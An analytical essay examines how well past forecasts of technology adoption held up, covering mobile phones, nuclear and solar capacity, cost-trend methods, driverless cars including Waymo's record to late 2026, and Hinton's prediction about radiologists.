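Half of American adults were online by 2000, but they did only about 1% of their shopping there. A forecast of online shopping based on the number of internet users would have been far too early. Online sales rose from 1% to 16% of retail over the next 24 years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that implies a growth rate of about 0.12 a year, the same rate at which electric motors spread through American factories. Online sales would then reach half of all retail in the late 2030s. The ceiling is probably lower, since people still like to go to shops.

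Yet forecasts of online sales in dollars were too low. In early 1998 analysts suggested that American online retail might reach $7 billion by 2000, and it reached about $28 billion. Even that was a tiny share of what Americans spent, so the same person could have underestimated online sales by a factor of four and overestimated the threat to shops.

### Mobile phones and the forecast for AT&T

According to a popular story, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many people would have mobile phones by 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says the forecast was made in 1980 for the United States, where the actual number of subscribers was 109 million. So What?, a business newsletter, says McKinsey was estimating the global market. If so, the error was even larger, because the world had about 315 million subscribers by the end of 1998 (Gregson, 1999, *Powerful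 Global Players to Dominate New Millennium*).

The newsletter's version closely follows one in The Economist's October 1999 survey of the mobile phone industry. Both give the same reasons for McKinsey's pessimism: heavy handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high prices. None of these accounts cites the McKinsey report, so the story traces back to a magazine article written almost twenty years after the event, and the number, the date and the country could all be slightly wrong.

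The story also simplifies what AT&T did next. AT&T gave up its cellular business to the new regional phone companies as part of the antitrust settlement that broke up the company in 1984. Low expectations probably made the business easier to give up. AT&T returned to the industry in 1994 by buying McCaw Cellular for about $11.5 billion.

Other forecasts of the time have better sources, and they were also far too low.

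| Forecast | Outcome | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 US subscribers by 2000 (McKinsey, as usually told) | Passed in 1987 | -13 years |
| Over 2 million US subscribers by 2000 (Donald Porter, 1984) | Passed in 1988 | -12 years |
| Under 1 million US subscribers by 1990 (early industry estimates) | 5.3 million in 1990 | Passed 1 million in 1987 |
| 200,000 Australian users within a decade of launch (Telecom) | 250,000 in 1991 | At least 6 years too late |

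Porter was the marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, a phone company, and had reason to exaggerate. According to RCR Wireless, a trade newspaper, his forecast seemed boastful when fewer than 50,000 Americans had signed up. The early industry estimates come from a 1999 article in the newspaper, which adds that forecasts made in 1993 were again too low. Corner (2013) recalls that most pundits kept underestimating Australian demand for several years.

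A forecast of growth from 50,000 subscribers to 2 million in sixteen years implied growth of 26% a year. In *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry*, Anderson (1995) told Congress that the actual number rose from 340,000 in 1985 to 5.3 million in 1990, or 73% a year. The first handheld phone cost about $4,000 in 1983, and most early customers had their phones installed in cars. Forecasters who had that product in mind were setting the ceiling of the S-curve at the number of business people who could afford a car phone. They might have been right about the demand for a $4,000 phone, but the price fell.

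Telecom companies could also be much too optimistic. In 1970 AT&T launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, and its executives predicted a million sets by 1980. It never had more than a few hundred subscribers. Bill Eager wrote in a 1994 book that American revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion a year by 2000, according to a collection of early internet predictions at Elon University. In 2001 the industry was still waiting for wireless data to take off, according to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, a column of old headlines, and revenue did not pass $10 billion until about 2006. The industry therefore overestimated demand for data in the 1990s while it was underestimating demand for phone calls.

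### How long technologies take to reach a country

Examples like these can be chosen selectively, so it helps to look at many technologies at once. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention.

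Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the later data. They did not use the share of people who had adopted a technology. They used quantities such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of computers, which also reflect how heavily people use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, had found that such quantities do not follow a logistic curve. After allowing for income, their path looks roughly like this:

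log of use in year t = a + c·t + b·ln(t - T)

Here T is the year the technology arrived, a sets the country's level of use, and c·t is a steady trend. The last term adds b / (t - T) to each year's growth rate, a boost that fades with time. If b is 1, a boost of 5% a year means the country has had the technology for about 20 years, and a boost of 2% means about 50 years. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

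For merchant steamships and motor ships, which they date from 1788, this method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The Japanese estimate fits the data badly because Japan lost almost its whole merchant fleet in the Second World War. In a 2008 draft, which gave an average lag of 47 years, Comin and Hobijn could use only 836 of 1,278 estimates. Most of the rest put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. They also took b and c from American data and applied them everywhere, so the method could give the wrong date for a country where use grew differently for other reasons.

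### Whether lags are shrinking

In the same draft, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. In an earlier study, they had concluded that diffusion sped up markedly after the Second World War, so the timing of the change depends on the data and the method. They note that the trend cannot continue in a straight line. The internet's average adoption lag is about six years, and if lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, a technology invented in 1997 would have no lag.

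Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and treated the decline as a percentage, which avoids that problem. They found an average lag of 42 years. By their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 typically reached Western countries after about 37 years and the rest of the world after about 79. For a technology invented in 1980, the lags were about 11 and 14 years. The gap between the two groups fell from 42 years to less than four.

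The gap in intensity of use, however, widened. The same trends imply that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1980 only about 25% as intensively. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in adoption lags and intensity together produced about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820. A forecaster who correctly predicted when computers would arrive in a poor country could therefore have greatly overestimated how much people there would use them.

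*How do new technologies diffuse* updates the figures with energy technologies and newer phone networks.

| Technology | Dated from | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
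| 4G phone networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have shrunk a great deal for digital technologies, but solar power took longer than electricity did. The length of a lag also depends on the starting date chosen. The paper dates electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but electric cars were on the roads in the 1890s, and counting from then would more than triple the lag.

Lags are shortest for successive generations of mobile networks, which phone companies could build partly on existing masts, for customers who already had phones. The recent convergence in intensity of use also comes from these networks, but the paper measures their use by the number of people within reach of a signal, so someone who lives near a mast but can't afford a phone counts as a user. WIPO (2026), the UN agency that published the paper, is likewise describing access rather than use when it reports that innovations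 are now available to people worldwide almost instantly.

Recent technologies also seem to spread faster than they do because slow adopters are missing from the data. Comin and Hobijn's data stop in 2003, so the longest lag they could show for the internet was 20 years, compared with more than 170 for railways. Unrealised forecasts raise the same problem. Missing slow adopters can't explain the whole decline in lags, because lags also fell in Western countries, where nearly every technology on the list arrived long before 2003.

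### Lags and forecasters

These data sets contain no forecasts, so they can't show whether anyone expected technologies to spread faster than they did, but they can supply a base rate. A forecast that a new technology would reach the average country within ten years of its invention would have been wrong for every technology on Comin and Mestieri's list except the internet. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, differences between technologies explain 54% of the variation in adoption lags and differences between countries only 18%, so a forecaster should mainly consider which past technologies the new one resembles.

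The base rate has limits because it measures the lag from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not to the point when most people have it. Most forecasters also begin later than invention. Porter made his forecast in 1984, eleven years after the first mobile phone. And the data cover only technologies that succeeded, so they leave out the Picturephone.

A long adoption lag does not mean that forecasters were too optimistic. Mobile phones took 14 years to reach the average country, yet forecasters in the 1980s expected them to spread far more slowly than they did. Personal computers also took 14 years, and Pake was about right on when he would have a screen on his desk.

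## Nuclear power and solar power

The telephone industry expected too many Picturephones and too few mobile phones. Energy forecasters made the same two mistakes on a larger scale. They expected about ten times as many American nuclear reactors as utilities built, and only a small fraction of the solar panels that people installed. Both sets of forecasts are of capacity, the most power that plants can deliver at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). A large reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW.

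### Reactor forecasts from 1962 to 1979

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both regulating and promoting nuclear power. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975) lists successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity for 1980, the earlier ones from the AEC. The table compares some of these forecasts with actual capacity from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*.

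| Year of forecast | Capacity expected in 1980 | Year the country reached it | Timing error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 GW | 1976 | -4 |
| 1964 | 75 GW | 1985 | +5 |
| 1966 | 95 GW | 1989 | +9 |
| 1967 | 145 GW | Not yet | At least +46 |
| 1972 | 132 GW | Not yet | At least +46 |
| 1974 | 102 GW | Not yet (the 2012 peak was just under 102 GW) | At least +46 |

The 1962 forecast was too low, as the country had about 52 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. After that forecast, utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers, and the AEC kept raising its figures. Resources' *Atomic power plants*, written around the end of 1967, noted that the top of each old range tended to become the bottom of the next. The 1974 forecast was almost twice the actual figure for 1980, even though it covered only six years. Any reactor due by 1980 had to be under construction already, so the main uncertainty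 was how long builders would take to finish.

The errors for 2000 were much larger. Gielecki and Hewlett (1994), in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, report that in 1972 the AEC expected between 825 and 1,500 GW. In December 1974 it still expected between 850 and 1,400 GW, although the forecast for 1980 had fallen by a third since 1971. The actual US figure in 2000 was 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Goodman and Krymm's main estimate for the whole world was 3,600 GW, and the actual total was about 350 GW.

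By 1979 official forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 2000 had dropped to about 340 GW. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, also projected capacity if the government issued no more construction permits. It expected a peak of 152 GW in the early 1990s, but the country had only about 99 GW then. Even this projection was about 50% too high, because it assumed that utilities would finish every plant for which they had a permit.

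### Why utilities stopped building

Reactor orders did not reliably lead to working plants. By the end of 2003, American utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ever ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, counted 232 GW in operation, under construction or on order at the end of 1974, and treated this as proof that nuclear power had grown faster than the AEC forecast in 1967. Fewer than 65 GW were running when Buck's history was published. Even if utilities had finished all 232 GW, they would have had to order about 600 GW more to reach the AEC's lowest forecast for 2000. No American utility completed a reactor ordered after 1973 until 2023.

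One reason was that growth in electricity demand slowed. Forecasters in the early 1970s expected demand to keep growing by 7 or 8% a year for the rest of the century, but it grew by 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. At 7%, demand in 2000 would have been about six times its 1973 level, compared with about twice that level at 2.9%. If everything else in the AEC's 1972 forecast had been right, slower demand growth would have cut it from 825–1,500 GW to about 290–520 GW. That is still three to five times the actual figure, so most of the remaining error must come from reactors winning a smaller share of the market than forecast.

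Reactors also cost far more than utilities had expected. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. Those low prices caused part of the boom in orders that forecasters extrapolated. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, estimated that its first Browns Ferry reactors would produce power for 2.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2.9 for coal. A year later it judged the two costs to be about equal.

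The Congressional Budget Office report *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* covers 75 American plants begun after 1965 and finished by 1986. On average, they cost more than three times the first estimate. Utilities raised their estimates as they gained experience, but estimates made when plants were 90% complete were still about 14% too low.

Regulation added to the costs, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990, largely because of new safety requirements. But the collapse in orders began before the accident. By September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to a count quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

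Goodman and Krymm knew about most of these obstacles and discussed financing, licensing and public opinion, but they still expected nuclear power to make up almost 40% of the world's generating capacity by 2000. They also expected the quadrupling of the oil price in 1973–74 to make reactors more attractive, since fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. The price rise did make them more attractive, but it also slowed the growth of electricity demand, and inflation and high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance.

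Reactors produced 21% of American electricity in 1993, so the AEC was right about their capability but wrong about how many utilities would buy.

### Solar projections since 2009

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2009 edition projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar power in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, a timing error of -14 years.

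Later projections repeated the mistake. According to Pulse Ghana, the IEA expected in early 2016 that the world would add about 50 GW a year before growth levelled off. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the main scenario in the 2018 outlook had yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* describes two commercial forecasters that also did badly. The actual figures in the table are rounded because organisations count solar capacity in slightly different ways.

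| Projection | Yearly additions expected | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | About 10 GW on average until 2030 | About 17 GW in 2010 |
| IEA, early 2016 | About 50 GW | About 75 GW in 2016 |
| IEA, 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | About 600 GW in 2024 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 GW in 2021 | About 175 GW in 2021 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | No more than 120 to 125 GW through 2024 | About 600 GW in 2024 |

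A gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity than a gigawatt of reactors, because panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud. The panels added in 2024 generate roughly as much in a year as 90 large reactors, which is close to the output of the American nuclear fleet. But solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024.

The IEA replies that its main scenario is not a forecast. The scenario, called the Stated Policies Scenario since 2019, shows where the policies that governments have adopted or announced would lead. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because a scenario that holds policy fixed has to leave out changes such as the large increases in support for solar power in Germany in the 2000s and China in the 2010s.

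But sales can grow even under fixed policies, because falling prices attract buyers who need no subsidy. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey discusses a graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the IEA's projections with actual additions. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected nearly flat additions from there. The IEA could have noticed from these yearly corrections that its projections were always too low.

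The IEA's more ambitious scenarios, which assume stronger policies, were also too low for solar, according to a study of all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 described in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The study found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the IEA avoided one of the AEC's main mistakes. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie sold forecasts rather than scenarios, so they can't use the IEA's defence.

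### Forecasting from cost trends

Solar panels spread largely because they became cheap, so better forecasts of their price might have led to better forecasts of their use. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested two ways of predicting costs, asking experts for a range of likely costs and extending past trends. The trends were extended using either Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, or Wright's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

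Meng and colleagues made trend forecasts using only the data available at various past dates, then compared these forecasts and the experts' answers with actual costs in 2019. They covered six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The trend forecasts' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated the 2019 cost for five of the six.

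This is good evidence against the idea that experts are always too optimistic about progress, though it covers only a small group of related technologies over no more than ten years. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warned that their result does not show that trend-based forecasts are generally more accurate than experts' forecasts.

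Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a broader test of forecasts based only on past cost trends, using 53 technologies from transistors to Japanese beer. For each starting year, they took the average annual change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and used it to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts, many of which overlap.

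In their simplest model, costs follow a steady trend with random shocks that accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from getting the trend slightly wrong. With m = 5, the sum is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of the sum, so it is about three times as large at twenty years as at five.

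Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trends predicted. A bias toward overestimating speed would produce this result, but few of their technologies have long enough records to test for it. Their selection may also have hidden some disappointments. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse could have been dropped in the same way.

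Solar panel prices fell faster than even their past trend implied. A panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and a continued decline of about 10% a year would have brought the price to about 15 cents in 2030. Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt in 2024.

Assuming that production would keep growing at its past rate, however, would have been too optimistic. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used a past growth rate of 32% a year for cumulative production, on a logarithmic scale, and noted that most of the literature expected growth to slow. The world had about 140 GW of solar power at the end of 2013. At that rate it would have had about 4,600 GW at the end of 2024, but it had about 2,200. Growth did slow, but by much less than the experts expected.

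Experts may have been reluctant to publish dramatic forecasts. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that anyone who predicts an 80% fall in cost within ten years risks being "laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast.

### Does the size of the unit explain the errors?

One proposed explanation is that forecasters underestimate how fast societies adopt small products made in factories and overestimate how fast they adopt large ones built on site. A 1 GW reactor has the same capacity as 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels. A panel maker can change the design and see the result within months. Reactor builders waited years, which Gielecki and Hewlett note made it hard to apply the lessons of one plant to the next. Most American reactors were also custom designs, and the industry moved to large sizes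 before it had much experience with small ones.

Buyers also take less risk with small units. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that this lets technologies such as solar panels and heat pumps spread faster than power stations, but that their growth is especially hard to project because it depends on many conditions that vary between countries. Fast growth alone does not explain why forecasts were too low, because forecasters could have allowed for it.

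Batteries fit the explanation well. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that put the price of storage at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years early.

Wind power doesn't fit this pattern well. Turbines are very large, and crews put them up on site, but their costs fell much faster than experts predicted in a 2015 survey. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

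French planners, like American ones, overestimated electricity demand. In 1973 they expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours in 1985, and it used 303. French reactors were also about as large as American ones. Yet the French utility EDF did not abandon a single reactor order, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, and France ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed. The main difference was that EDF, a single state-owned company, could keep building when American utilities cancelled reactors.

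Small factory-made products can also disappoint. The Picturephone was one, and it failed almost completely. Solar panels were already being made in factories in 1979, when President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000. The country missed that goal by a wide margin. A goal is not a forecast, but this one shows that hopes for solar power were once much too high. The record of forecasts that proved too low therefore depends partly on starting the count after the 1970s.

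Design complexity and the need to customise each project may be better guides than size to how quickly a technology's cost will fall. Wind turbines are large, but manufacturers sell them in standard models. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for estimating the speed of cost declines from experts' ratings of a technology's complexity and customisation. Researchers tested it on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat for a generator. The estimated ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs, though three technologies are a small test.

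Complexity still predicts only cost, and a falling cost does not guarantee buyers. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of concentrating solar power fell by about 7% a year, but the world has only around 7 GW of it because the cost of solar panels fell faster.

The forecasters' own interests may also matter. The AEC was responsible for building up the industry whose growth it was predicting, while the IEA had no such stake in solar power. That would fit Tichy's finding that people closest to a technology are the most optimistic about it. But the experts in Meng and colleagues' comparison specialized in the technologies they were asked about, and most of their cost forecasts were still too high.

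## Driverless cars and radiology

Reactors and solar panels had worked for years before anyone forecast how many the world would have. But in the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies gave dates for self-driving cars, which did not yet work.

"Self-driving" can describe very different cars, which engineers classify on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, within limits such as a mapped area or good weather. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, but nobody has built one.

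### What the companies promised

MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reported that driverless cars were always "five years" away. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised them to everyone in five years. Elon Musk of Tesla made a similar forecast in 2014, and in 2015 Google again said five years. Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017) listed carmakers' dates for self-driving cars and what each company meant by an autonomous car. The table scores these forecasts and a few others by the stage they describe: what a car can do, a service in one city, or common use.

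| Forecast | Year named | Stage | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: self-driving cars available to everyone | 2017 | Common use | Not yet | At least +9 |
| Google, 2015: a finished self-driving product | 2020 | Service in one city | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 | 0 |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Capability | A Tesla owner reported a similar trip, to South Carolina, at the end of 2025 | About +8 |
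| Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides are driverless | 2021 | Common use | Not yet | At least +5 |
| Ford: a high-volume Level 4 car in commercial operation | 2021 | Common use | Not yet | At least +5 |
| Toyota: a car joins and leaves highways and changes lanes by itself | 2020 | Capability | Toyota sold a supervised version in Japan from 2021 | +1 |
| Nissan: a car handles city intersections by itself | 2020 | Capability | Not yet in a Nissan on sale | At least +6 |
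| BMW: a car drives itself on highways and in cities | 2021 | Capability | Not yet in cities | At least +5 |
| GM's Cruise: a driverless service in San Francisco | 2019 | Service in one city | Opened to the public in 2022 | +3 |
| Musk, 2019: a Tesla completes whole trips without intervention | 2019 | Capability | Chosen customers got a supervised test version in 2020 | +1 at best |

The two forecasts of a service in one city were the most accurate, though Google's was right only if "product" can mean a taxi service in part of one metropolitan area, since people still can't buy the car. All the forecasts of common use failed. For example, Lyft's co-founder promised that a driverless fleet would provide most rides "across the country" (quoted in Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021*, 2021).

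Technologists also got capability forecasts wrong, which weakens the idea that they mainly misjudge users. Some of these forecasts were wrong about the company but not about the industry. In 2020, the year Nissan had named, Waymo was carrying the public in cars that could handle city intersections without a driver. However, Waymo's cars had expensive sensors and stayed inside a mapped area, while Nissan and BMW were talking about cars for ordinary drivers.

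Firms sometimes postponed a launch when the target date came. Emerj quotes Cruise's chief executive as saying in 2019 that the San Francisco service needed many more test miles and would not launch by the end of the year. Other firms left the business. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and GM gave up on Cruise's taxis in 2024, a year after one dragged an injured pedestrian along the street.

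Musk set the boldest dates. In February 2019, according to The Next Web (2019), he expected that within the year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a parking lot and drive the whole way to the destination. Two months later he forecast more than a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each.

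### Waymo's record up to December 2026

Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In November, Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) put the number at 15.

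Rides grew even faster at first. They rose from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which means they doubled about every five months. The article's guess was that Waymo would probably reach a million a week by early 2026 if this continued. The arithmetic was right, but growth slowed. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) puts the figure at a little over half a million in November 2026, so the latest doubling had taken about a year and a half.

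Waymo is still tiny compared with ordinary driving. By June 2026, its cars had covered a total of 271 million miles without a driver. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, more than ten thousand times as far. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to show that nearly half of the company's miles in California were driven without a passenger, even in a record month of 1.5 million rides.

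The safety evidence for city streets is good. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without that allowance, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

A company's figures about its own product deserve suspicion, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found similar results. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less frequent overall but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles for a useful estimate. The institute still had to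 rely on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to publish it.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, the second halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

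Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because they might drive into freeway construction zones. In November it issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The June recall had therefore not fixed the freeway problem. A regulator can take back part of a service that already has customers, which a forecaster who assumes deployment only grows would have missed.

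### A sceptic's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also checks 20 forecasts that car and technology executives made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due, and none had come true.

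| Brooks's prediction | His date | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | 15 cities |
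| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Close to this in San Francisco since 2024 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city has plans to |

Brooks was much nearer the truth than the executives, but his forecast was too slow on at least one item. He wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the taxi he had expected no earlier than 2032. He doesn't consider this a plain miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and in 2018 everyone meant cars that needed no such help. That is a fair point about what the companies had promised, but in a later post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counted services with remote staff towards the 50 cities. By that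 rule, the 2032 date was eight years too late, and the 2021 date was also slightly late if Phoenix's suburbs count as a major city.

In the same post, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction safe, 18 months before it fell due. Waymo had five cities in 2025, and he expected it to have ten in 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. By November 2026 it had 15, so it would need to slightly more than triple in 2027, close to its growth in 2026. Opening 35 cities in a year is much harder than opening ten, particularly for a company that has just withdrawn from freeways, so Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

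Brooks also predicted some things too early. He admits he was "way too optimistic" about electric cars, and thinks his 2031 deadline for an area without human drivers is in grave danger of being missed. His scorecard still counts the electric car prediction as correct, because "no earlier than 2027" is wrong only if the event happens before then. Anyone who makes mostly predictions of this form will score well whenever change is slow, however slow it is, so the scorecard detects excessive pessimism better than excessive optimism. Brooks says he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

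### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that software would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

The forecast was partly right about reading images, and early evidence came quickly. In 2017 a Stanford team's program beat the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays. In 2020 a Google team reported that its software had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on mammograms. Both tests used stored images and a single diagnostic question. A Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women was a stronger test. Software sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of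 them instead of the usual two. The clinics found 29% more cancers and radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

By the end of 2025 American regulators had authorised about 1,000 AI devices for radiology, roughly three quarters of all their authorisations for medical AI. In surveys by the European Society of Radiology, the share of members using AI in their work rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024, though people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Use was often light. Wu and colleagues examined American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two medical AI procedures with more than 10,000 claims each, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease. Claims omit software that a hospital pays for itself, so they understate use, but not by enough to hide AI taking over radiologists' work.

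Meanwhile the profession grew. The number of radiologists treating patients under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, rose by about 17% between 2014 and 2023. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Average pay was about $520,000 that year, 48% more than in 2015, or about 10% more after inflation. In Britain, which trains fewer radiologists, the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortage of consultants at 29% in 2024.

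If American hospitals had started following Hinton's advice in 2017, they would have lost the five classes that finished training between 2022 and 2026, roughly 5,500 doctors or 15% of the workforce. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Why the job remained

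One reason is that most of the tools are narrow. A typical product looks for one condition on one kind of scan, such as bleeding on a head CT, while a radiologist reading the same scan has to notice anything else that is wrong. Tools can also perform worse at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained software to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons it did significantly worse at hospitals that had not supplied the training images.

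Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's work. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. Suppose software cuts reading time by the Swedish figure of 44% and everything else takes as long as before. A radiologist would then spend about 16% less time per scan and could handle about 19% more scans. Demand growth of 3% a year would absorb that gain in about six years.

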